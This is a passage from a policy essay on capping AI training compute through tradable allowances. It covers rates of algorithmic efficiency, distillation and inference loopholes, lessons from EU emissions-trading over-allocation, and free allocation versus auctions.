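| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64, with updated data |
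| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small retrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, after removing hardware gains | 3 | Not stated |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, statistical estimate | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200, for a forecast of 20 |
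| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

AI companies know more about the rate of algorithmic progress than they publish. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names the training compute of models since 2024 as the data researchers most need. A compute market would produce this data, since each developer would have to report its runs. Until the data is available, g = 3 is a reasonable illustration for pre-training and may be well below the current rate for training as a whole.

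Even an accurate average would hide large differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or a little over threefold a year. But some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Within single companies, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

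A more efficient developer can get more from an allowance and will often pay more for it. If it buys allowances from a developer half as efficient, those allowances yield twice as much effective compute for the same number of FLOP. Trade could therefore raise effective compute even in a year with no new discoveries.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

The estimates treat an innovation as a fixed multiplier, but some innovations help large runs much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining models with old and new methods. Their oldest baseline was the LSTM, a type of language model common before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's models. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

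The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of leading models in 2023 by their measure, and calculated a total gain of 3,360 times. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, and a factor of 3.7 to dividing compute better between a larger model and more training text. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of nine years' progress, though they noted that this might be too low because the design also helped developers use more compute.

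Over the whole period, the new calculation gives a rate of about 2.1 times a year. This depends on a large extrapolation, since the biggest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. Even so, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute within the experiments themselves. It rose from 7.9 to 29 times when Gundlach and colleagues set a stricter target for prediction error, which takes more compute to reach.

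Under a cap that keeps runs small, g may therefore be lower than it has been at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as frontier runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 380-fold at the first rate and about 25-fold at the second. Most of the 25-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, without which progress would be much slower.

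Forethought concludes that a hard ceiling on each run would work better than people had assumed. MIRI's draft treaty also bans some research on algorithms, on the grounds that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the case for that ban is weaker if much of the improvement depends on larger runs. Letting runs grow while holding algorithms back looks harder, because at a large enough scale even a badly built Transformer would be so much better than an LSTM that researchers could hardly miss it.

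An aggregate cap without a per-run ceiling would provide less of this benefit, because one developer could still buy allowances for ever larger runs. Algorithms that improve with scale would then keep producing larger gains until a single run used the whole cap.

An authority that asks companies for g also needs to specify how to calculate it. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. But the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model trained with the new methods on the original 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 2.5-fold rise. The second calculation is the relevant one for a cap that stops runs from growing.

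Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that use a mixture of experts (only some parameters active for each token), each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the design has a constant twofold advantage over them. The effective compute under a cap therefore has no definite value until the authority names both the base year and the methods it is comparing.

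Slow progress in small runs is not a safe assumption. Patel and Han got most of their gains from better data, and did so in very small models. They suspect that careful data selection matters less as models grow, whereas the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more convincingly than algorithms that need scale. But Forethought cites studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts reaches 7 or 20 times and keeps growing with compute. Nobody has yet measured the effect of scale on reinforcement learning with similar care.

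### Gains outside pre-training

Reinforcement learning has been one of the largest sources of recent progress, but most estimates of g barely account for it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who looked only at FLOP would have mistaken GPT-5 for a step backwards. If the cap covers post-training, as it should, developers will still move their allowances to whichever stage of training gives the most improvement.

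Distillation can make training look more efficient than it is. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student needs much less compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Leaving the teacher out of the count makes such a student look more than 30 times as efficient. Under a cap, one teacher could produce many students, and a teacher trained before the cap started would have used no allowances.

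A rule could count part of a teacher model's compute toward each student's total, but several students may share a teacher, and a developer may have trained on the outputs of a rival's model without disclosing it. Counting only the compute used to generate the training text and train the student would be simpler, but would leave distillation with most of its advantage. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself take the student beyond the best teacher. It would therefore do more to weaken a cap meant to stop capabilities from spreading than one meant to slow the frontier.

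Developers can also improve a model's outputs by spending more compute when people use it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or try several answers and choose the best. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer could train with a tenth of the compute or less and compensate by using about ten times as much inference compute per request.

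A training cap does not count that inference, which keeps getting cheaper. Extra inference would be expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but its cost would be much less of an obstacle for a valuable research project. The cap would therefore limit what a model can do cheaply for everyone more than what it can do for a few users with large budgets.

### Whether a cap would slow innovation

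All the figures so far cover years when compute grew quickly. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A cap would end that growth, and algorithms may then improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on this assumption. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments, then:

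rate of change of A = k × A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ′

Here k is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and k′ measures how much research speeds up with extra compute. After a period of adjustment, the growth rate of A equals k′/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast. Growth also halves in the model's measure of capability, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

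If E is constant, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose β and k′ are both 1, close to the ratio of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. Efficiency then rises by the same amount every year instead of multiplying. If it starts at the rate that g = 3 implies, it reaches about 6.5 times its original level after five years, compared with 243 times if g had stayed at 3.

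The evidence for this model is incomplete. Whitfill and colleagues found that capability rises roughly steadily with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments limit new algorithms. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed capability growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption that experiments are the limit also matters for the design of a cap, because if small experiments need no allowances, as in Christoph's scheme for high-stakes runs, E can continue to grow as chips get cheaper.

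Many discoveries seem to need little compute. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated what the original experiments required. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. Nine used almost no FLOP, though some of these needed many chips for a short time. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover them 25,000 times.

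These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute the research used. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But the researchers could probably have managed with less if their compute had been limited.

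Barnett's findings are compatible with Gundlach's, because a researcher may need little compute to invent a method but a great deal to discover how valuable it is. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation that depends on scale can look unremarkable in a small test. A strict per-run ceiling would still let researchers invent methods but make it harder to identify those that would greatly improve a larger model.

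A cap would also make efficiency more profitable. In the earlier example, chips for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's cost about €53 million, so a method that saves a tenth of the compute is worth €5.3 million. If the developer also has to buy 38 allowances at €3.6 million each, the same method is worth €19 million. Developers would assign more researchers to improving efficiency and look for methods that work well in small runs. Barnett considers it plausible that strong caps would push research in this direction.

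The usual example is DeepSeek, whose efficiency Bornstein and Bedi attribute to American export controls. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although companies tend to cite themselves, which may inflate its share. Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress, because the restricted countries already have enough chips for most of the research.

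It is much less clear that the controls made DeepSeek faster. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Some companies with no shortage of chips had larger advantages, including Microsoft, whose figure was about 60, mostly for small models. Epoch AI argues that if efficiency improves several-fold a year everywhere, a company that catches up months later should need much less compute anyway, especially if it distils its rivals' models. DeepSeek could also learn from competitors who were free to train at full scale, whereas under a cap that covered everyone, nobody would be publishing the results of larger runs for others to copy.

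A cap that included experiments would probably reduce g, because some direct evidence points to a slowdown, while the case for an acceleration rests mainly on one ambiguous example. But it would be unsafe to assume a large reduction. A cap on large runs alone would reduce g less, since most of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue would remain legal and unlimited.

AI systems that do research could upset this estimate, because they run on inference compute, which a training cap doesn't limit. Tadepalli models a world with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome. But Tadepalli assumes that training and experimental compute never run short, and a cap would make them scarce. If experiments are the constraint, even a million automated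 researchers would spend much of their time waiting for allowances. However, g could still rise under the cap if these systems can make progress by reasoning, writing better code and improving data. An authority worried about this would also have to limit inference used for AI research, as Larsen and Dean do in their definition of capabilities research.

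## Setting the first cap without issuing too many allowances

To set the first cap, an authority has to estimate how much compute developers would use without one. If it issues more allowances than that, no developer has to change its plans, and allowances are worth little. Better algorithms get more from each FLOP every year, so a cap that starts too loose won't tighten by itself. The EU issued too many emissions allowances twice, first because it had poor data and then because of a recession it could not have predicted from its data.

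### The surplus of 2005–2007

For the first trading phase, each EU government drew up a national plan setting how many allowances to give its power stations and factories. Nobody had previously needed emissions figures for exactly those installations, so governments collected them in a hurry in 2004, mostly from the companies themselves. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, point out that a company's allocation would depend on the figures it submitted, so it had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. Officials cross-checked the figures, and companies had an interest in stopping competitors from exaggerating, but there was little time for verification. Governments also averaged emissions over different periods, from two years to six.

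The European Commission cut the plans by 290 million allowances over the three years, but that still left too many. In 2005, installations received 2,088 million allowances and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, which left a surplus of 81 million, or 3.9%. The surplus was about 8% when allowances that governments had held back for new plants and auctions are included.

The price fell before the Commission had published the full data. An allowance cost €29.20 on Monday 24 April 2006. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their emissions were 7% and 15% below their allocations, and France soon reported a similar surplus. By Friday the price had fallen 54%, to €13.35. It later dropped almost to zero, because companies could not carry first-phase allowances into 2008.

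Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005, so only the emissions figures could have surprised them. Until those figures came out, companies had been paying up to €30 each for allowances that were in surplus. A compute authority could reduce this risk by publishing total compute use every quarter, for all developers at once.

### Telling over-allocation from abatement

A surplus doesn't prove that an authority issued too many allowances. Some companies may have cut their emissions in order to sell allowances, which is the purpose of the market, and others may have produced less than they expected. To separate these causes, economists estimate what emissions would have been without the system, which they call the counterfactual. Over-allocation is the amount by which allowances exceed the counterfactual, and abatement is the amount by which actual emissions fall below it.

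Ellerman and Buchner started from the companies' own figures, which showed emissions of about 2,080 million tonnes around 2002. Because the economy had grown since then and emissions per unit of output were falling more slowly than in the 1990s, they judged that emissions would have risen by 1 to 2% a year, to between 2,140 and 2,210 million tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were 130 to 200 million tonnes lower.

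If the companies had exaggerated their starting figures, however, some of this reduction never happened. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the exaggeration would have to be about 5% in western Europe and 12% in the east to explain the whole reduction, and they thought a systematic bias that large was unlikely. They concluded that the system had probably cut emissions by 50 to 200 million tonnes.

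One simple test proposed for over-allocation starts with two sums for a country: the surpluses of all the installations that had allowances to spare, and the shortages of the rest. The difference between the two sums is then divided by the larger one.

| Country, 2005 | Total of surpluses (million) | Total of shortages (million) | Difference (million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 6.9 | 0.007 | +6.9 | +1.0 |
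| Germany | 46.2 | 25.3 | +20.9 | +0.45 |
| United Kingdom | 14.5 | 50.9 | −36.4 | −0.72 |

A ratio near +1 means that almost no installations were short of allowances, which is difficult to explain by abatement or luck. Lithuania had only three installations with a shortage. Germany's ratio could occur in a working market with some cheap abatement. Ellerman and Buchner treated ratios above 0.6 as suspicious and estimated over-allocation in 2005 at up to 100 million allowances.

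Later work also found both over-allocation and abatement, but less abatement. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated counterfactual emissions statistically from historical industrial emissions. Over the three years, they found over-allocation of about 376 million allowances, or 6%, and abatement of 107 million tonnes, or 1.8%. That is about 36 million tonnes a year, less than Ellerman and Buchner's lower limit for 2005. They also found that some emissions were higher than they would have been without the system.

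These methods would work badly for compute, and an authority could go years without knowing whether its market had any effect. The ratio test needs many participants, and with five or six developers a single cancelled project could change the result. The counterfactual is also much less certain. Ellerman and Buchner could narrow growth to between 1 and 2% a year, but an analyst of compute might have to allow for anything from threefold to fivefold growth. Suppose developers used 1,000 units last year and 2,900 this year. The cap reduced compute by 3% if they would otherwise have used 3,000, and by 42% if they would have used 5,000.

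### The surplus after 2008

The second over-allocation resulted largely from the recession and had little to do with bad baseline data. By 2008 the EU had verified emissions data for every installation, and it expected the cap for 2008–2012 to be demanding. But emissions fell by more than 11% in 2009, according to the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012), while the supply of allowances kept rising on a schedule fixed years earlier.

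International credits made the surplus larger. A company could pay for an emission cut outside the EU under the Kyoto Protocol and surrender the resulting credit in place of an allowance, which freed that allowance for someone else. By early 2012 the surplus had reached 955 million allowances, of which 549 million came from credits.

The surplus then doubled within a year. Companies surrendered 1,058 million credits for 2008–2012, according to CDC Climat Research, a French research group, and almost half of those were for 2012 alone. Companies were rushing to use credits that stricter rules would soon exclude. The EU was also selling some of the next phase's allowances early. The surplus reached almost two billion allowances by the end of 2012, according to a Commission announcement carried by Mondo Visione. That was roughly a year's emissions. In 2013 the allowance price was below €4, according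 to the legal news service Out-Law.

Few people in 2007 expected such a deep recession, so better forecasting would not have prevented this. The credits, however, were a design choice, and a compute authority could easily repeat it. If developers could earn extra allowances by paying for safety research, or import them from another country's market, the authority would have to subtract those allowances from the number it issued. Otherwise the cap would be loosest when demand was weak.

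### Who has the baseline data

Developers know best how much compute they have used for training. Cloud companies know some of this too. Christoph notes that they already meter customers' use to the GPU-hour, which is the same unit as a chip-hour. Chip makers know what they have sold. A compute authority would therefore start with better physical records than European governments had in 2004.

Those records don't show how much of the work was training. If a million H100s perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year and developers use 20% of that for training, the baseline is 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they use 30%, it is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An authority could count every chip correctly and still set the cap 50% too high by assuming 30% when the true share was 20%. Only the developers' own job logs would show the true share, and developers may not have sorted old jobs into the categories a new law uses.

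Forecasts are harder to check than records. Almost every developer would gain from a high forecast, because it supports a larger cap and, if the authority gives allowances away, perhaps a larger share for that developer. High forecasts also please investors. Unlike European factories, AI developers have few competitors who could contradict their forecasts, and those competitors all want a loose cap too.

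An authority could give less weight to any forecast that a developer has not backed with financial commitments, such as chip orders and electricity contracts. These commitments put an upper limit on the developer's compute for next year, but they don't show how much of the new capacity will go to training and how much to serving customers. The authority could ask for that split in advance, publish each developer's forecast beside its actual use a year later, and rely less on later forecasts from developers that had exaggerated.

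### Where to draw the entry line

The authority also has to decide which developers need allowances. The United States debated this question in late 2026, for a safety bill rather than a quota. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed safety duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

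By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected on X that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise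 Costs*, 2026).

Sacks is right that a fixed FLOP threshold covers less expensive training runs over time. At €2 per chip-hour, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about €14 million. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the same run will cost about €2 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford. The framework's financial condition answers much of this objection, because a company with a €2 million training run and modest sales would stay exempt. But financial limits also go out of date. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, put the revenue figure at about $100 million.

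Fixed costs are also proportionally higher for small developers in an allowance market. Suppose monitoring and verification cost each developer €500,000 a year. That adds almost 4% to the cost of a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than 0.04% to a run of 10²⁷. A higher compute threshold would spare small developers this expense, but it would leave fewer companies to trade and more compute outside the cap.

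The authority could apply the threshold to a corporate group's total training compute over the year, to stop developers from splitting their work into smaller runs. It could also exempt every developer's first 10²⁵ FLOP, so that no developer faces a sudden bill on crossing the threshold. But if 100 developers used the full exemption, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP without allowances, as much as a cap of 1,000 allowances permits.

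The cap and the baseline must cover the same compute. Suppose all developers together would use 4,000 units next year, 500 of them below the threshold for needing allowances. An authority that wants a 10% cut and issues 3,600 allowances has issued too many, because only 3,500 units need allowances. To find out how much compute falls below the threshold, the authority has to collect reports from developers that don't need allowances, so it makes sense to set the reporting threshold well below the allowance threshold.

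### A cap that allows threefold growth

Suppose covered developers used 10²⁷ FLOP of compute, equal to 1,000 allowances, in the year before the market opens. The authority expects demand to quadruple in the first year and issues 3,000 allowances. The cap binds if developers would otherwise use more compute than it permits, so demand must more than triple for it to bind.

| Growth in demand without a cap | Allowances developers want | Effect of issuing 3,000 |
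|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2,000 | 1,000 left over, a third of the total |
| Threefold | 3,000 | None left over and nothing given up |
| Fourfold | 4,000 | Developers give up 1,000 units, or 25% |
| Fivefold | 5,000 | Developers give up 2,000 units, or 40% |

If demand only doubles, the surplus is 33% of the allowances issued, compared with 3.9% before the EU price fell in 2006. Demand could plausibly fall that far short of the forecast if chips arrive late, electricity is scarce, developers have trouble raising money, or they use new chips to serve customers instead of for training. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but that rate is a poor guide to total demand because it describes individual large runs, not the total for all developers.

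The error also carries over into later years. Suppose the authority has promised threefold growth every year, so it issues 9,000 allowances in the second year. Even if demand returns to fourfold growth, it rises only from 2,000 to 8,000, and the cap still doesn't bind. It first binds in the third year, when developers want 32,000 allowances and the authority issues 27,000. If demand instead grows 3.3-fold a year from 2,000, the cap doesn't bind until the sixth year. These dates assume that nobody saves unused allowances. Saving them would delay scarcity further.

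An authority that based the second cap on actual use would do better. It would issue 6,000 allowances, three times the 2,000 that developers had used, and demand of 8,000 would again exceed the cap by a third. But developers would have a reason to use more compute in the first year to raise the second cap, and those who had planned around 9,000 allowances would feel cheated.

### Whether to start loose

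One can defend a loose first cap on the grounds that regulators learn from it. The EU's first phase produced verified emissions data, working registries and trained verifiers, and it probably cut emissions a little despite the surplus. Christoph gives a similar account, in which critics pronounced the market dead until regulators tightened the cap. A cap that is much too tight could do more political damage than a loose one. If demand grew fivefold in the example, developers would have to forgo 40% of their planned training in the first year, with chips already ordered, and they would press for the law's repeal.

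The EU's record after 2008 weakens this defence. The surplus began to build in 2009, but the European Commission did not set out options for a lasting remedy until November 2012. Its first step was only to delay the sale of 900 million allowances. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (January 2014) forecast that without further action the surplus would grow to 2.6 billion allowances by 2020 and still be 2.1 billion in 2028. The reserve built to absorb it did not start until 2019, ten years after the surplus appeared.

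A ten-year delay was bad for a market where emissions change by a few per cent a year. It would make a compute cap irrelevant, because demand that grows fourfold a year is 64 times as large after three years. The EU could make up for a loose cap with a tighter one later, but a compute authority can't undo the training of a model. Companies with surplus allowances would also have a financial interest in opposing any correction.

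A trial period with mandatory reporting and no cap could provide the data without creating a surplus. Relying on voluntary, unaudited reports instead would repeat the mistake of 2004. The trial could build on the audited disclosures that Lifland proposes, but a market would also need reports that follow the future law's definition of training compute, and fines for false figures.

But nothing limits developers' compute during a year of reporting. In the example, they would use 4,000 units during the trial, so a cap allowing threefold growth would start at 12,000 allowances. If the authority had opened the market at once, it would have issued 9,000 for the same year. It could still issue only 9,000, but developers who had just quadrupled their compute could then only slightly more than double it. Developers might also train more during the trial to raise their baseline. To prevent this, the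 authority could base the baseline on a year that ended before it announced the plan and have auditors reconstruct that year's compute use from job logs and cloud bills.

A shorter trial followed by a cautious first issue would probably work better than a full year without a cap or a generous cap at once. After six months of audited reports, the authority could issue 2,000 allowances for the first year and announce that it would release up to 1,000 more if later reports showed demand on course to exceed 3,000. If demand only doubled, the authority would keep the extra 1,000 and there would be no surplus.

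Ellerman and Buchner warn that adjusting allowances afterwards removes some of the incentive to cut back. The danger is smaller when the adjustment depends on total use rather than each company's own, but with so few developers, one could bring its training runs forward to trigger the release of withheld allowances. Even so, an authority can withhold unissued allowances much more easily than it can take back those companies already own.

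## Free allowances or auctions: who gets them first

After deciding how many allowances to issue, an authority has to choose their first owners. At €3.6 million each, as in the earlier example, 1,000 allowances are worth €3.6 billion a year. The authority can auction them or give them away in proportion to past use (grandfathering) or output (benchmarking).

### How each method works

Under grandfathering, the authority picks a baseline period and gives every firm allowances for the same fraction of the compute it used then. If the fraction is 0.9, a firm that used 100 units of compute gets 90 allowances. The authority can lower the fraction over time. Grandfathering needs only one set of records, but it gives the most allowances to the heaviest users, including those that wasted compute.

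Benchmarking uses a different formula, which Bornstein and Bedi write as:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The EU bases each benchmark on the most efficient 10% of producers in a sector and lowers it every five years, according to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026). Suppose a product's benchmark is 1.5 allowances per tonne. A factory that makes a million tonnes gets 1.5 million allowances, whatever it emits. If it emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, it must buy 500,000 more. If it emits 1.4 million, it can sell 100,000. The allocation is also multiplied by an assistance factor, which is usually 1, but an authority can raise it for firms that might move abroad or lower it for firms that broke the rules.

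In an EU auction, bidders state how many allowances they want and at what price. The auctioneer accepts the highest bids until the allowances run out, and every winner pays the lowest accepted price. The authority doesn't need to know any bidder's history or output. About 57% of EU allowances now go to auction and companies get the rest free, according to *Q&A*, an explainer on the climate news site Carbon Brief (Dwyer, 2026).

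### Why the first owner may not matter

*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, a 1972 paper by the economist David Montgomery, showed that a competitive market can reach the cheapest way of meeting a cap from any initial distribution of allowances. A firm that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so the allowance costs the firm as much as one it had to buy. The initial distribution makes some firms richer and others poorer, but it doesn't change how many allowances each firm uses.

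The earlier example of developers A and B, with 14 allowances between them, illustrates this. If both bid at an auction what each unit of compute is worth to them, the lowest accepted bid is €60 million, slightly less than the €65 million they agreed on in private bargaining. The table shows each developer's net cost at €60 million, including the value of the compute it gives up.

| First distribution | A's net cost | B's net cost | Authority's revenue |
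|---|---|---|---|
| Seven allowances each | €30 million | €160 million | None |
| All 14 to A | A gains €390 million | €580 million | None |
| All 14 to B | €450 million | B gains €260 million | None |
| Auction | €450 million | €580 million | €840 million |

In every row, A ends up using five units and B nine, and the compute they give up is worth €190 million.

Economists call this the independence property. VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal politicians* traces a closely related idea to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that under certain conditions the initial distribution of property rights does not affect efficiency. The independence property is politically convenient because a legislature can use free allowances to win support without making the cap looser or more expensive overall.

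The independence property can fail because of market power, transaction costs, firms that don't minimise their costs, or allocations that depend on what a firm does. Hahn and Stavins list these causes in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. They found support for the property in some existing markets but not all.

Transaction costs should be a minor problem for compute, since legal fees are small compared with an allowance worth millions. Market power is a more serious risk when a few large buyers dominate. Rivalry could also prevent otherwise profitable trades. If developers A and B start with seven allowances each, A could sell two to B for €120 million and give up compute worth €90 million, a gain of €30 million. But A will refuse to sell if B's larger model would take more than €30 million of business from it. Both developers then use seven allowances,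 so who trains what depends on the initial allocation. In an auction, A could keep allowances from B only by outbidding it.

An established company can borrow to buy allowances, while a start-up with an equally good use for them may not find a lender. Free allowances would help the start-up, but it would get none under grandfathering.

### Windfall profits in European electricity

In the first two phases of the EU ETS, governments gave power companies most of their allowances free, and the companies charged customers for them anyway. A coal power station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. With allowances at €20 a tonne, each megawatt-hour uses up allowances the company could have sold for €18. The company therefore runs the station only if the electricity price covers its fuel and other running costs plus €18. When coal stations set the market price, customers pay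 the extra €18 and the company keeps it.

Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO₂ Cost Pass-through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100% of the cost of CO₂. This broke no rules, and economic theory had predicted it.

Since 2013, power companies have had to buy nearly all their allowances, with exceptions in some lower-income countries. This moves the money from shareholders to governments, but it doesn't make electricity cheaper, because a company loses the same €18 whether it bought the allowances or received them free. The EU ETS has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Over the same period, companies received free allowances worth about €255 billion.

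AI developers would probably pass on the allowance price less directly than power stations do. A power station needs allowances for every megawatt-hour it generates, but a developer needs them only to train a model, so the allowance price doesn't add to the cost of answering each request. However, a cap that binds makes the most capable models scarcer, so their owners can charge more for them. A developer with free allowances would earn that extra income without having paid for the right to train.

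### Leakage

The main argument for free allowances is that they limit leakage, which happens when companies move production to countries with looser rules and keep emitting there. Dwyer reports that ten EU countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, wrote in March 2026 that the EU ETS was an "existential risk" to important industries. Bornstein and Bedi expect "AI leakage" if developers have to buy their allowances, so their scheme gives the allowances away.

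Free allowances discourage a company from leaving only if it loses them when it goes. Suppose a developer has 38 free allowances, enough for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If it trains the model abroad and keeps the allowances, it can sell them for €137 million. A developer that must buy its allowances saves the same amount by moving the run. The EU therefore reduces a factory's free allocation when its output falls. A July 2026 proposal would also make companies that relocate outside the EU give allowances back, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026).

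Free allocation would do less to stop AI training from moving abroad than it does to keep steelmaking in Europe. Steel is expensive to ship, but a developer can train a model on another continent and copy it home over a network. Developers would also move training abroad because there are too few allowances, even if those allowances are free. If they want 4,000 allowances and the authority issues 3,000, they are 1,000 short and can do the remaining training abroad.

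A charge at the border deals with leakage more directly. In 2026 the EU began to phase in its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers of certain goods for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. A compute authority could similarly require allowances for every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer trained it. But it would have to verify training runs in foreign data centres, perhaps without the host country's help. The requirement also would not cover models trained and used only abroad. A treaty that included every country with large data centres would leave developers fewer places to train outside the cap.

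### Ending free allocation

The EU designed CBAM to replace free allowances, and existing law phases them out by 2034 for the industries CBAM covers. On 17 July 2026, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 2038. Starting in 2028, the proposal would also return 15% of the free allowances that companies lose because of CBAM. Exposed industries outside CBAM would remain eligible for free allowances of up to 100% of their benchmark.

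Under the proposal, from 2031 a company receiving free allowances would have to draw up a verified plan for cutting emissions in the EU and invest an amount equal to the allowances' full value. It would get 80% of the allowances once the authorities approved the plan, and the other 20% only after it showed the promised emission cuts at the end of each five-year period. S&P Global (2026) quoted the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, as saying, "Free allocation does not mean free cash". Greg Van Elsen of Climate Action Network Europe, an environmental group, replied that the allowances "were never meant to become a permanent subsidy".

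Negotiations have mostly made free allocation more generous. The Commission proposed about 80 million extra free allowances for 2026–2030 after industries complained about new benchmarks for heat and fuel. In November, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million, worth more than €10 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) breaks this total down into 88 million made available by existing rules, 28 million that some installations had failed to qualify for, and 5 million for the most exposed industries.

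In December 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee backed significantly more free allowances than the Commission had proposed, but with stricter conditions, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026). A company could get 95% of its free allowances in 2031 for having a plan, but by 2040 it would get none without verified investment and emission cuts. The most efficient companies would receive 10% extra. Negotiators aim to agree on the whole reform by the end of March 2027.

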